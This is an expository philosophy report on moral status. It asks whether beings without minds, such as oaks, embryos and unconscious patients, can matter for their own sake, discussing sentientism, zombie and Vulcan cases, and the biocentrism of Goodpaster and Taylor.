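# Moral status that does not depend on psychological features

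## What moral status is, and what would make it non-psychological

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons to treat it in certain ways, and those reasons do not derive from anyone else's good. Nearly everyone now grants this status to adult human beings, but there is much less agreement about other cases. A person might do wrong by damaging or killing an old oak, a human embryo a few days after conception, a hospital patient who will never regain consciousness, or a dog. Philosophers disagree about which of these the person would also *wrong*, in the way that one wrongs somebody by hitting or cheating them.

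Most theories base moral status on mental features. A dog feels pain, wants its dinner and recognises its owner. The oak, as far as anyone knows, has no mental life, the embryo does not have one yet, and the patient no longer has one. If moral status rests on mental features, the dog easily qualifies, while the other three need a special argument or are excluded. Some writers in environmental ethics, and others in the debates over abortion and the end of life, think that moral status can rest on something else, such as being alive or being human. "Moral status", "ground" and "psychological" each have more than one meaning, so it is hard to judge whether these writers are right before settling what they would have to show.

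### Mattering for one's own sake

The bioethics chapter *Moral Status* starts from a contrast that hardly anyone disputes. Someone who harms another person for no reason wrongs that person, while someone who wrecks a fine painting or a working car may well wrong its owner but does not wrong the object itself. On the chapter's analysis, X has moral status if and only if moral agents (beings who can act on moral reasons) have obligations, for X's sake, about how they treat X. Cars lack moral status because our many obligations concerning them do not exist for their sake.

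The idea of a *directed duty* sharpens the same contrast. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (Jonker 2020) explains the idea with a promise. Someone who promises to help Stephanie move house ought to help and also owes it to her to help, so breaking the promise wrongs her. Burning down her house would wrong her too, even if she were a stranger. The duty not to burn the house down concerns the house, but everyone owes it to Stephanie. Duties about oaks may likewise be owed to the landowner or the neighbours.

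Talk of owing and wronging suits some moral theories better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, hold that a being's moral status consists in its interests counting toward that total. They can add that agents owe it to the being to count its interests, but their theory does not need this. The simpler formula, that there are reasons to act for the being's own sake, suits both utilitarians and those who speak of owing and wronging.

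A thing can matter a great deal without having moral status. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, separates moral status from moral significance, which a thing can have just because it affects beings that matter for their own sake. He grants that it would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a valuable artwork for one's own convenience, but denies that either has moral status. A forest may matter only because it gives a village water and firewood. Kant similarly thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals for the sake of human beings, because it breeds habits that people then turn on one another.

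One way to tell whether an act wrongs a being itself or only wrongs others is to imagine a case in which no one else is affected. *Moral Status* gives the example of a wild bird that somebody beats to death. The bird has no owner, and nobody will ever find out, so no property is lost and no animal lover is upset. The act still seems wrong, and the best remaining explanation is that it wrongs the bird.

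This test needs care, as a case in Harman's *Sacred mountains and beloved fetuses* (2007) shows. A tribe worships a mountain and believes that any human presence harms it. Some hikers know this and could use other mountains nearby, but prefer the sacred one because the walking is a little better. Harman thinks they have a reason to stay off it even if the tribe will never learn that they went. She denies that the reason is for the mountain's sake. On her account, mistreating what people worship can be bad for those people whether or not they hear of it. So a reason not to do something can concern other people even when the act has no visible effect on them. An intuition that it would be wrong to fell the last oak in secret is therefore some evidence that the oak has moral status, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

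The strength of a reason is also a poor guide to moral status. A parent has more reason than a stranger not to kill a particular child, but this doesn't give the child a higher status. The parent has a special obligation in addition to the reason that the child's status gives everyone. Reasons that come from moral status are *impartial*, meaning that they hold for every moral agent, whatever that agent's ties to the being. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry extends this to intelligent Martians. The strength of a reason can also depend on how much a being would lose. If a rescuer can save either a human adult or a rabbit, Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both think that death is usually a much smaller loss to the rabbit. That alone would justify saving the human, even if the two had the same status.

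Many definitions also mention interests. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, define a being's moral status by its interests mattering for its own sake. *Moral Status* tightens its two-part analysis by requiring that X have interests and that the obligations be based on them. The chapter also holds that only sentient beings have interests, and together these claims rule out the oak without any examination of its case. A broader use of the word, on which a tree has an interest in water, would no longer rule out the oak but would still exclude a mountain or a stretch of wilderness by definition. The two-part version is better because the question is whether such things could matter for their own sake, and it leaves interests as one possible explanation of moral status.

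### Full and partial status

*Full moral status* is the highest degree of moral status. People usually ascribe it to ordinary adult humans and think it is equal among all who have it. Its core is a very strong presumption against interference. One may not kill a being with full status to save several others, or for the sake of art or world peace. Even if the stakes were high enough to override the presumption, there would still be reason for regret. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help such beings and to treat them fairly, whereas a farmer need not worry about fairness when dividing feed between his cows and his chickens.

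*Partial* status is any moral status short of full status. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers says that a being with full status matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, while partial status requires only that a being matter for its own sake to some extent. The moral reasons for treating a being with partial status well may be the same ones but weaker, so that less is needed to outweigh them. Or there may be fewer of them, so that a chicken's status, for example, counts against hurting it but not against killing it painlessly. Even very low status differs from none, because cutting up something that has it would require a reason, though a modest one might be enough, whereas cutting a fingernail requires no reason at all.

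Not everyone accepts that moral status comes in degrees. Kant recognised only one moral status, and Harman has argued that equal harms to two beings with moral status always matter equally. If there are degrees, what a defender of non-psychological grounds has to prove depends on whether they claim some moral status or full moral status. Someone who says that an oak has some moral status can still accept a leaking roof as reason enough to cut it down, whereas someone who says that an embryo has full moral status cannot accept destroying it even for research that would save several lives.

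Beliefs about full moral status also provide much of the reason to look beyond the mind. Most people believe that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full status and that dogs do not. Yet an infant who will die young and a dog may have similar mental capacities and similar things at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that no existing account fully captures this common belief. One response is to give up the belief. Another is to suppose that the infant has something the dog lacks, other than a present mental capacity.

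### Grounds, sufficient conditions and necessary conditions

Suppose that a dog has moral status because it can feel pain. Its capacity for pain is then the *ground* of its status, meaning the feature that gives it that status. The dog also has a nervous system, a heartbeat and canine ancestors. Any of these might be a reliable sign that it can feel pain, but none of them is the reason that kicking the dog wrongs it.

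The capacity for pain is a *sufficient* condition for moral status if anything that can feel pain has moral status. A ground that confers moral status without other features is a sufficient condition, but not every sufficient condition is a ground. If every healthy adult dog can feel pain, then being a healthy adult dog is also sufficient for moral status, but the animal still matters because it can suffer, not because it is a dog.

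Calling the capacity for pain a *necessary* condition means that nothing without it has moral status. This claim covers oaks, embryos, mountains and everything else, so no fact about the dog can establish it. The dog's status might rest on its capacity for pain and the oak's on something else. *Moral Status* defends the claim that all and only sentient beings have moral status, with a separate argument for each half. It argues for "all" because there is no good reason to disregard the interests of any being that has them, and for "only" because beings without sentience have no interests. A reader can accept the argument for "all" and stay undecided about "only".

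Necessary conditions are also easy to mistake for grounds. As things stand, a dog must be alive to have moral status, but only because dead dogs feel no pain. A theory can therefore mention life without resting moral status on it. Elizabeth Harman has proposed that a being has moral status at a time if and only if it is alive then and is conscious at some time in its life, a formulation that *The Ever Conscious View* (2011) quotes and criticises. A permanently unconscious patient who used to be conscious meets this condition, but a living oak does not, because it is never conscious. Being alive is therefore not enough for moral status on Harman's proposal.

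### Minds without consciousness

A *psychological feature* is a mental state or capacity, conscious or not, such as feeling, perceiving, desiring, reasoning or acting for reasons. The definition includes capacities because a dog under anaesthetic feels nothing but still has moral status. *Consciousness* is narrower, and a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. *Sentience* is narrower still, and is the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad.

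The literature concentrates on consciousness, but a being without consciousness could still have psychological features. One example is the *philosophical zombie*, an imagined being that behaves and functions like a human but has no consciousness. A zombie arguably has intelligence, rationality and agency. Chalmers thinks it more likely than not that zombies would lack moral status, partly because he would steer a runaway trolley into five of them to save one conscious human. But he is unsure, and he allows that their psychological features might give them some moral status.

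If a zombie mattered because of what it wants, plans and does, its moral status would rest on psychological grounds. It would be a counterexample to the claim that moral status requires consciousness, but it would not support moral status for an oak, which has no plans. The inference from trees to zombies is easier. Chalmers remarks that if a tree can have partial moral status, then presumably a zombie can as well.

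In *Non-human moral status*, Shepherd makes a case that minds without consciousness can have moral status. He argues that people learn what is valuable in a mental life mainly by introspection, which reaches only the conscious part. When they imagine an unconscious mind and find nothing worth protecting, their judgement may reflect only the limits of introspection. He imagines a creature with no consciousness that rears its young, looks after its companions and carries out long-term plans, or at least does things closely analogous to these. He leans towards thinking that it deserves protection from people who would exterminate it for a minor convenience. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, he calls the view that consciousness is unnecessary for moral significance "non-necessitarianism", and notes that few hold it. The features that count in favour of protecting Shepherd's creature are still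 all mental, or close to it.

Shepherd also reports terminology from the philosopher Henry Shevlin that separates the two issues. Shevlin describes consciousness-based theories as making consciousness necessary for *psychological* moral patiency ("patiency" is another word for moral status). This leaves open whether something could matter for other reasons, such as ecological ones. The two issues are easily confused in work on AI systems. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists authors who think that moral status or welfare may not need consciousness, but several of them appeal to preferences, goals or agency, which are all psychological. David Gunkel, who is also on the list, rejects the idea that moral status rests on any property of the being.

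On some theories, including the one *Moral Status* adopts, a desire involves a disposition to feel satisfaction when one gets what one wants. A zombie would then have no desires, only inner states that steer its behaviour as desires would. On the standard functionalist view, which identifies mental states by their role in producing behaviour and other states, those inner states would still be mental. The broad definition of a psychological feature above follows that view.

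### How far a ground can stand from a mind

Proposed grounds for moral status differ in whose mental capacities they depend on, and when. The table lists them in order, from those most closely connected with the being's own present mind to those with no connection to it.

| What the status depends on | Example of a proposed ground | Classification used here |
|---|---|---|
| The being's present mental capacities | A dog has moral status because it can feel pain | Psychological |
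| Its own past or potential capacities | An embryo has moral status because it will become a person | Psychological, if the being does have the capacities at some time |
| Capacities typical of its kind | A baby born without the higher brain has moral status because human beings typically reason | Non-psychological |
| Capacities of others related to it | A mountain has moral status because a tribe worships it | Non-psychological |
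| No mental capacities | An oak has moral status because it is alive and has a good of its own | Non-psychological |

A *good of its own*, in the last row, is whatever makes things go well or badly for a being, whether or not the being can feel or want anything. The embryo example comes from Harman's *Creation Ethics* (2000), which proposes the Actual Future Principle. This principle gives some moral status to an early fetus that will become a person, and none to one that will die before it has any feature that confers status by itself. Under this principle, two embryos with identical cells could differ in moral status because of what happens to them later.

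Whether moral status can be non-psychological depends on where we draw the line in this table between psychological and non-psychological grounds. If only present mental capacities count as psychological, then anyone who thinks the unconscious patient keeps her moral status because of her past conscious life already accepts a non-psychological ground. On this definition, it is easy to answer "yes", but the answer doesn't help us decide whether trees have moral status. If instead a ground is non-psychological only when it involves no mind at all, then the mountain's being worshipped is a psychological ground, because worship is a state of mind. So is membership in the human species, if the species matters because its members typically think and care. Only the last row of the table is then non-psychological, and the dispute is only about oaks, rivers and ecosystems.

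The rest of this report uses a definition that falls between these. A ground is non-psychological if it is not a psychological feature of the being that has the status, and a being's own mental states and capacities count as its features whenever in its life they occur. This definition fits the actual dispute, which is about whether a thing must itself have a mind to matter for its own sake. The baby born without the higher brain never has one. If that baby has moral status because of what other humans can do, then a being can matter without a mind of its own, even if its status depends on the minds of others.

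The distinction is between grounds for moral status, and the same being can have grounds of both kinds. A patient who is no longer conscious may have moral status because she was once conscious, which is a psychological ground, or because she is a living human being, which is not. Potential is the hardest case to classify. An embryo that dies in its first week never has any mental capacity, so a view that gives it moral status for its potential alone relies on a biological fact about it. That view counts as non-psychological, even though nobody would think the potential mattered if it were not the potential for a mind.

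## The argument that only beings with minds can matter for their own sake

People who deny moral status to oaks rarely do so because of anything particular about oaks. They usually rely on a general argument that excludes everything without a mind:

1. To matter for its own sake, a being must have a sake, meaning that someone could act on its behalf and not just on behalf of others.
2. A being has a sake only if it has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it.
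3. Only beings with minds have interests.
4. So only beings with minds have moral status.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the oak matters for its own sake has to reject at least one of them. Delon's *Agential value* describes a version that adds a step between interests and minds. In this version, things can go well or badly for a being only if it has a point of view, and only sentient beings have one. For example, a cat has a point of view but a machine that dispenses cat food does not.

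### Feinberg's version and Singer's

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, published the classic version of this argument in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). He was asking which beings can have rights, but his reasoning also applies to moral status. He argued that a being can have rights only if other people can represent and benefit it, and that nobody can represent or benefit something that has no interests. Feinberg thought that interests consist of wishes, urges, aims and the like. His list at first included directions of growth, which an oak has. He then excluded plants by adding that desires and aims presuppose something like belief, or at least rudimentary awareness, which an oak lacks even though it needs water.

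Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being must be able to suffer and enjoy things to have any interests at all. A boy who kicks a stone down the road does nothing against the stone's interests, because it cannot suffer, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked down the road. Singer calls sentience "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others" in *Practical Ethics* (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2023, *Boundaries of Consideration*).

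Both conditions exclude the oak, but they give different results for some other beings. A newborn mouse may feel pain without believing anything, so Singer's condition covers it more securely than Feinberg's. Feinberg's condition more securely covers what Chalmers calls a *Vulcan*, a conscious being that thinks, perceives and pursues goals but never feels pleasure or pain. A Vulcan plausibly has the desires and beliefs that Feinberg required, but on Singer's view it has no interests at all. The meaning of the word "interest" probably doesn't settle which mental feature a being needs, since two careful philosophers gave such different answers, each adding a view about what makes a life go well.

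### Whether "sake" and "interest" already assume a mind

People sometimes say that a painting is worth preserving for its own sake, meaning only that its value does not depend on its price or usefulness. Smithies recalls G. E. Moore's thought experiment about two worlds that no conscious being will ever see, one full of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a single heap of filth. The beautiful world seems better. Smithies can accept this, because a world can be good without being good *for* anyone. Creating the beautiful world would be worthwhile, though not for anyone's sake. Moore's example is therefore compatible with the premise that a being with moral status must have a sake, provided that moral status involves more than being valuable.

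The argument claims that only beings with minds have interests and that a being without interests has no sake. It works only if both premises are true under a single meaning of "interest." The word can mean whatever is good for a thing, or it can mean what a being wants or cares about. A vaccination is in a baby's interest in the first sense, even though the baby takes no interest in it. Rain after a drought seems to be in an oak's interest in the same way, and biocentrists use the word in roughly this sense. The first premise looks false under this wider meaning. It is safe under the narrower one, but it is no longer obvious that a being without interests has no sake. A defender of the oak will say that the tree has a good of its own and that someone who waters it acts on its behalf.

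Defenders of the argument can reply that the example of the baby does not support the wider meaning. The vaccination is good for her because it spares her pain and lets her go on to do things she will care about. If she were never going to feel or care about anything, it would be much less clear how the vaccination was good for her.

Everyone in this debate can accept that rain is good for oaks. Smithies compares this to saying that something is good for a machine. He says that one can damage or destroy a plant or a machine, but cannot harm or wrong it. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, describes a more generous way of speaking, on which a plant that flourishes or withers has a welfare, but not a welfare for itself, because how well it is doing does not matter to it. The disagreement is about whether something good for a being must matter to that being in order to give others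 a reason to act for its sake.

One can also hold that interests require a mind but not awareness. *The ethical relevance of the unconscious* defends the idea that even a wholly unaware patient can have interests that matter. If consciousness is important because of what it makes possible, and unconscious processes make comparable things possible, then those processes are important too. The relevant abilities include unconscious perception and perhaps unconscious thought, so this reasoning could apply to a patient whose brain still processes speech, but it does not support the view that a tree matters for its own sake.

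### Moral status without welfare

Suppose having interests is the same as having a welfare. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that a being could have moral status without having a welfare. His example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot and who decides what to do by rational reflection. Her judgements about what is worth doing are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she knows enough about the world to act on them competently, which she does. Nobody has implanted values in her that she cannot give up. Mogensen takes these conditions to be enough for autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. They do not include having feelings, and Artemis never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain.

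He then argues that a being without feelings has no welfare. This is obvious if welfare consists of pleasure. Mogensen thinks that if it consists of getting what one wants, only desires that involve some feeling should count. Other theories list several goods, such as loving relationships and the appreciation of beauty, and many of these involve emotion. Knowledge is harder to exclude. He suggests that Artemis might have only degrees of confidence and no outright beliefs, and so perhaps no knowledge. This suggestion seems designed to save the example. He admits that he cannot exclude every proposed good.

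It might be possible to wrong Artemis even if nobody can harm or benefit her. Mogensen borrows Warren Quinn's distinction between two parts of morality, one concerned with other beings' welfare and the other with respect for their authority over their own lives. Someone who secretly adds meat to a vegan housemate's stew wrongs her even if she needs the protein and her reasons for avoiding meat have nothing to do with her own good. Killing a person against her wishes seems about equally wrong whether she is young or old, happy or depressed, although the young and happy lose more. If respect for people's authority over their lives explains this, it also explains why it would be wrong to kill any number of beings like Artemis to get a hamster a huckleberry.

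Utilitarians will reject Quinn's distinction, and Mogensen does not try to persuade them. For others, Artemis is a serious difficulty for the premise that a being without interests has no sake. But her case does not support the oak's moral status. Artemis reasons, judges and plans, so her autonomy is a psychological ground, and accepting it only widens the range of mental features that can confer moral status. A defender of the argument can revise the premise to say that a being has a sake if it has either a welfare or a will of its own. The oak still would not qualify, because it has no will. However, the original premise rested on the simple thought that nobody can act for the sake of something with nothing to gain or lose. A defender who adds a second way of having a sake has to explain why there are no others.

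Mogensen leaves open whether Artemis would have to be conscious. On some scientific theories, the kind of organisation that makes rational self-government possible may itself produce consciousness. He also thinks perception may justify beliefs only when it is conscious. People with *blindsight* can detect objects in a part of the visual field where they experience nothing, but they don't seem justified in believing an object is there. If that is right, an unconscious Artemis could hardly be rational about the world around her. One could instead say that autonomy confers moral status only on conscious beings. Mogensen worries that this resembles a prejudice, because the same interference would wrong a conscious agent but not an unconscious one who governed herself equally well.

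### The zombie trolley cases

Chalmers varies the number of zombies in a trolley case to find out how much consciousness matters. When the choice is between one conscious human and one zombie, he judges strongly that one should save the human. When there are five zombies, he is less sure but still fairly confident. This second judgment shows at most that five zombies together matter less than one human. Zombies could still have partial moral status, as chickens do.

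He tests whether zombies matter at all by putting one conscious chicken on one track and a planet of humanoid zombies on the other. People disagree about this case, and his own intuition is quite unclear. In practice he would kill the chicken, even if he were certain that the zombies felt nothing, partly out of caution. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, then a thousand zombies have the same expected importance as one chicken, and a planet could hold billions.

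Smithies doubts that such choices measure moral status. He agrees about the five zombies, but he thinks people may hesitate over the planet because conscious beings could value zombies, much as they value rainforests. He says the same about the intuition that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be monstrous. Chalmers and Mogensen answer that killing Vulcans for a trivial benefit still seems wrong even if we stipulate that no one else has anything at stake in their survival. Chalmers also sets aside any good the zombies might do for others, and he is still uncomfortable about destroying their planet.

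Chalmers mentions the common view that trees and other living systems matter to some degree in their own right, and he does not try to refute it. This makes his cases less decisive than they look. His inference from trees to zombies also works in reverse, so anyone sure that zombies have no moral status should also deny it to trees. Since Chalmers is not sure about zombies, his cases cannot show that trees lack moral status.

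Zombies are a poor test of non-psychological moral status because, if a planet of them matters, their beliefs and goals are a likely explanation. A firm judgment that zombies have no moral status would be more informative. A zombie that is a physical copy of a human being is alive, has human biology and can be healthy or sick. If it had no moral status, neither being alive nor being biologically human could be enough for moral status. But this is the judgment on which intuitions are weakest, and a zombie built from silicon would not support either conclusion, because it would be neither alive nor human. A better test would use something that is alive but has no beliefs or goals on any ordinary theory of mind, such as the oak.

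### Why a mind might be necessary

Intuitions about imaginary cases would carry more weight if there were an explanation of why moral status requires a mind. Chalmers holds that a being has moral status because it has a welfare, and he thinks it plausible that welfare requires consciousness. Hedonism would explain why, since only conscious beings feel pleasure. But he rejects hedonism because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates a wonderful life. Most people think a simulated life goes less well than a real one with the same experiences, so how well a life goes cannot depend only on experience. If welfare also includes knowledge or getting what one wants, it is unclear why an unconscious being could not have a welfare, since some knowledge and desires seem to be unconscious.

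His tentative answer is that these other goods can have value for a being only because it is conscious. A thing must be something *to* a being to be valuable for it, and things are something only to conscious beings. But if forests and zombies do have a welfare, he adds, it is a partial kind that is not anything to them, and his explanation would cover only the fuller kind. This leaves room for the sort of good that biocentrists ascribe to plants.

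Smithies, responding to an earlier statement of Chalmers's view, objects that it presupposes what it is supposed to explain. If some of the things that make a life go well are not experiences, the view needs to explain why a being must be conscious to have them. His own explanation starts from Peter Railton's principle that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Smithies develops this *resonance constraint* to argue that a being can have a welfare only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act. He imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor, sees red things, thinks "That is red", and is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. According to Smithies, nobody can benefit the Blob by bringing red things closer, or harm it by destroying it, because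 nothing matters to it.

Smithies then argues that attitudes give reasons only when they involve a disposition to feel pleasure. Quinn imagined a man with a brute disposition to turn on any radio that he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear anything and doesn't enjoy turning the radios on. The disposition helps explain what he does, but it gives him no reason to do it. Smithies thinks Vulcans are in the same position, so they have no welfare or moral status, and neither do zombies. Chalmers replies that Vulcans differ from the radio man because they believe that their goals, such as advancing science, are important. He is also inclined to reject the resonance constraint, since consciousness might be good for a being that has no attitude towards it.

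The resonance constraint counts against the oak only if it extends to beings without minds. Railton stated it for persons, and much of its plausibility comes from how strange it would be for something to be good for a person but not appeal to her at all. Mogensen describes a lawyer who sincerely believes that he would be better off in a small town, but who is glum and can barely get out of bed whenever he visits one. It is hard to believe that small-town life is good for him. The example works because the lawyer has feelings that count against his belief. An oak has no attitudes, so nothing in it could conflict with its supposed good. Smithies can answer that this makes the oak like a stone, to which nothing matters either. This answer is convincing for stones, which hardly anyone thinks can flourish, but it only restates the disputed view when applied to oaks.

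Sentientists disagree about why sentience confers moral status. In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025), Willem van der Deijl holds that a being matters because it has a *level* of welfare. He rejects the explanations that consciousness is valuable to the one who has it and that sentience confers a capacity for welfare. As Lee points out in *Speciesism and Sentientism* (2022), having a welfare level of zero differs from having no level. On this view, a person whose life contains equal amounts of good and bad might be at zero, while a stone has no level. Biocentrists will still want to know why a healthy oak has no level either.

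### The charge of prejudice and the burden of proof

Pluralists think that agency, empathy or sociality can ground moral status as well as sentience, or instead of it. Perry, in *Why Sentience Should be the Only Basis of Moral Status* (2024), replies that an account based on sentience alone avoids redundant concepts and explains more. On this account, moral theory could no longer distinguish persons from other sentient beings, and people ought to favour animals' interests far more often than they do.

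The redundancy objection is strongest against features that accompany sentience. A dog that feels for its companions can also suffer, so it already matters whether or not empathy is a ground of moral status. The objection is weaker against autonomy if someone like Artemis is possible. It is weaker still against counting life as a ground, because being alive would be the oak's only ground. Simplicity is a reason to reject that ground only if nobody has duties to oaks that need explaining, and that is disputed.

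Critics have also compared sentientism with speciesism, the view that human interests matter more than the equal interests of other species. Shelly Kagan argued that if Singer appeals to a widespread intuition to defend counting only the interests of sentient beings, speciesists can appeal to one too. Lee denies that the two views are on a par. The main argument against speciesism is that equal interests matter equally. Applied to a human and an octopus in equal pain, this argument assumes that the octopus has interests, which almost everyone accepts. A parallel argument for an oak assumes that the oak has interests, which most philosophers do not accept. Lee concludes that some non-humans clearly have interests but no unconscious thing clearly does, and by "clearly" he means that nearly everyone accepts the claim.

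This might seem circular, since the oak's defenders dispute the majority's opinion about interests. Lee answers that he has not tried to show that oaks lack interests, only that the case for them needs a more contentious assumption. This is a fair answer, but it limits what he has established. His asymmetry blocks the argument, by analogy with racism, that sentientists are biased, but it does not affect a direct argument that oaks have a good of their own. On the link between welfare and morality, Lee holds only that whatever has a welfare has moral status. Someone could accept this, agree that oaks have no welfare, and still believe that they have moral status on another ground. Excluding oaks requires the converse, that whatever has moral status has a welfare, and Artemis is a possible counterexample.

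Levy thinks many arguments for the importance of consciousness beg the question, because they credit consciousness with something that other mental states also provide. Gwen Bradford, for instance, imagines a prisoner who wants his children to flourish but cannot find out whether they do, and argues that he would be much better off if he were aware of their success. Levy replies that the prisoner lacks information, which a mind could have without any experience. Uriah Kriegel and Diane O'Leary appeal to the privacy of conscious experience to explain why people have dignity or deserve respect. But if Levy is thinking about giraffes, no one else will know unless he tells them, whether or not the thought feels like anything. Philosophers call a state *access conscious* when its information is available to the rest of the mind, and a machine could have such states without experience.

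Levy also criticizes a thought experiment in which God offers someone a life of astonishing achievement in exchange for giving up all conscious experience from then on. Kriegel would be no more tempted by this than if God proposed to destroy him and give the achievements to an identical duplicate. Levy suspects that this reaction is specific to a particular time and place. Homeric Greeks, who prized glory above life, might well have accepted the bargain for their own sakes, although he allows that they might have valued consciousness greatly and glory even more. Even if Kriegel's reaction is right, it shows how much a conscious person would lose by becoming unconscious, not that nothing can be good for a thing that was never conscious.

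Levy proposes that cognitive abilities account for much of a being's moral status. If consciousness alone made a being inviolable, it would be wrong to trap a few mice to protect grain that many people depend on, since mice are almost certainly conscious. He had already argued in *The value of consciousness* (2014) that functional and representational properties can explain much of what people value in themselves and their lives. Shepherd similarly thinks that attempts to explain why consciousness matters make room for explanations on which it is not necessary for moral status. These proposals would extend moral status to some unconscious minds, but not to an oak, which has neither phenomenal nor access consciousness.

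But the argument against the oak can follow the pattern Levy objects to. The claim that a mind is necessary because nothing matters *to* a mindless thing will convince only those who already think that a being's good must matter to it. Some of the philosophers Levy criticises also claim less than their emphasis on consciousness suggests. He reads Kriegel, O'Leary and Charles Siewert as holding that consciousness is necessary for a special protection against trade-offs with the welfare of others. Trees and bacteria might still have moral status without that protection.

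Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to think that a thing's good cannot give anyone a reason to act for that thing's sake unless the good matters to someone. That reason cannot depend on how they define "interest". The badness of suffering shows only that sentience is sufficient for moral status, not that it is necessary. Still, almost everyone accepts that a dog's pain matters for the dog's sake, and no one has an equally uncontroversial example of a mindless thing that matters for its own sake.

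Those who want to include the oak have to find such an example or give an argument that does not depend on one. They have to say what an oak's good consists in, how it differs from an engine's, and why it gives a passing stranger any reason to water the tree. Pointing out that rain is good for oaks is not enough, because oil is good for engines, and hardly anyone thinks that people owe it to engines to oil them.

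## Living things and the good of an organism

Biocentrism is the view that every living organism has moral status because it is alive and has a good of its own. It is the main attempt to defend the moral status of organisms without minds, such as oaks. Albert Schweitzer, the Alsatian doctor and theologian, urged reverence for all life in the 1920s. The arguments that philosophers still discuss came later from two Americans, Kenneth Goodpaster and Paul Taylor, who each tried to show that an organism can have moral status without being sentient.

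### Goodpaster on what sentience is for

In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), Goodpaster argued that being alive is enough for a being to count morally, and that any narrower condition is arbitrary.

Goodpaster's best-known argument is biological. Pain warns an animal that something is damaging it, and pleasure draws it towards food and mates. The capacity to feel presumably evolved because animals that had it were better at staying alive. Goodpaster suggested that sentience is therefore a means to something more important, and that it would be odd to care about the means while ignoring the end. An oak has the same end and reaches it with roots and bark. He added that the biology suggests this conclusion but does not prove it.

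That caution was wise, because what a capacity evolved to do doesn't settle what makes it valuable. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but nobody concludes that genes matter more than love. The argument would also imply that an organism's life is a mere means to copying its genes, because natural selection favours survival only insofar as it leads to reproduction. A sentientist can accept that feeling evolved because it kept animals alive, and still hold that staying alive mattered to no one before feeling existed.

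Feinberg had said that nobody can represent a thing without wishes or aims. Goodpaster replied that trees need sun and water, and that someone can speak up for those needs when a developer wants to pave the ground around them. He also separated whether a being counts morally from how much it counts, so a tree might count and still be outweighed by the reasons for building a car park. He accepted that nobody could live while giving full attention to everything that counts.

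### What is good for an oak

Taylor developed the most detailed version of biocentrism, first in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981; Spanish translation 2005) and then in his book *Respect for Nature* (1986). He starts with the idea of a good of one's own, which for an individual plant or animal is the full development of its biological powers. An organism does well if it is healthy and can cope with its surroundings through the normal life cycle of its species. A bulldozer harms a tree by crushing its roots, and someone who waters the soil benefits it, even though Taylor says that trees have no knowledge, desires or feelings.

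He relies on the wide sense of "interest". The teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* call interests of this kind welfare interests, as opposed to preference interests, which require conscious wants. Sentientists ask how anyone can harm a plant if nothing matters to it. Biocentrists answer that one can harm its welfare interests, whether or not it has preferences. A pile of sand has neither kind of interest, so nobody can harm it.

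Taylor describes each organism as a *teleological centre of life*, meaning that its activities work together towards goals. This is his answer to the suspicion that the oak's "good" is a human standard projected onto it. Acampora's *Towards a Philosophic Appraisal of Plants* quotes his 1986 definition of such a centre as "a unified, coherently ordered system of goal-oriented activities" that constantly tends to keep the organism in existence. An oak grows towards the light and seals off its wounds, and it need not intend to do either. Acampora thinks Taylor left the idea hazy and adds that the goals come from the organism's DNA, and that the organism must register its surroundings and respond to them. On this account, the facts about the oak determine what is good for it, so stunting is bad for the tree even if a gardener prefers it stunted.

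The advocacy group Animal Ethics rejects this step in *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings*, arguing that a good that a thing cannot experience is not its *own* good. Someone who mends a table, for example, does some good, but not to the table. The comparison with organisms is weak, because a table does nothing that could succeed or fail, and whether it is a good table depends on what people want from it. An oak would be healthy or diseased even if there were no people. Self-regulating machines are a closer comparison, and Taylor left open in 1981 whether they have a good of their own. His description seems right for oaks, at least, but it does not yet show that they have moral status.

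### From description to respect

Taylor says one can hold without contradiction that a being has a good of its own but no *inherent worth*. A being has inherent worth if every moral agent should take its good into account and realising that good is worth pursuing as an end in itself, for that being's sake. Inherent worth is very close to moral status. Anderson's reconstruction of the argument reads Taylor as holding that a being has inherent worth if and only if it has a good of its own, though the two are not the same thing. The argument needs something to connect them, and this cannot be an observation, because Taylor denies that inherent worth is a property science could detect.

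His connection runs through an attitude he calls *respect for nature*. People who have it aim to protect the good of wild organisms for its own sake. They regard actions that do so as duties, though other duties can outweigh them, and they are glad or sorry when organisms do well or badly. Loving nature is different, since some people do and others don't, whereas those who respect nature think that every moral agent should. No deeper moral principle supports this attitude. What can support it, in Taylor's view, is a picture of the world that makes it fitting. He calls this picture the *biocentric outlook*, and it consists of four beliefs:

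1. Humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as every other species.
2. Living things depend on one another in a web of ecological relations.
3. Each organism is a teleological centre of life that pursues its own good in its own way.
4. Humans are not inherently superior to other living things.

The first two beliefs are mainly biological claims. Taylor imagines the 600 million years since algae appeared as the length of a football field, with our species occupying the last 15 centimetres. He adds that humans could not survive without other species, many of which would do better without us. These facts may encourage modesty, but how recently a species appeared has no bearing on what matters for its own sake. Taylor says that ecological interdependence is a fact and not a moral norm. People who already respect organisms can use their knowledge of it to work out how to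 protect them.

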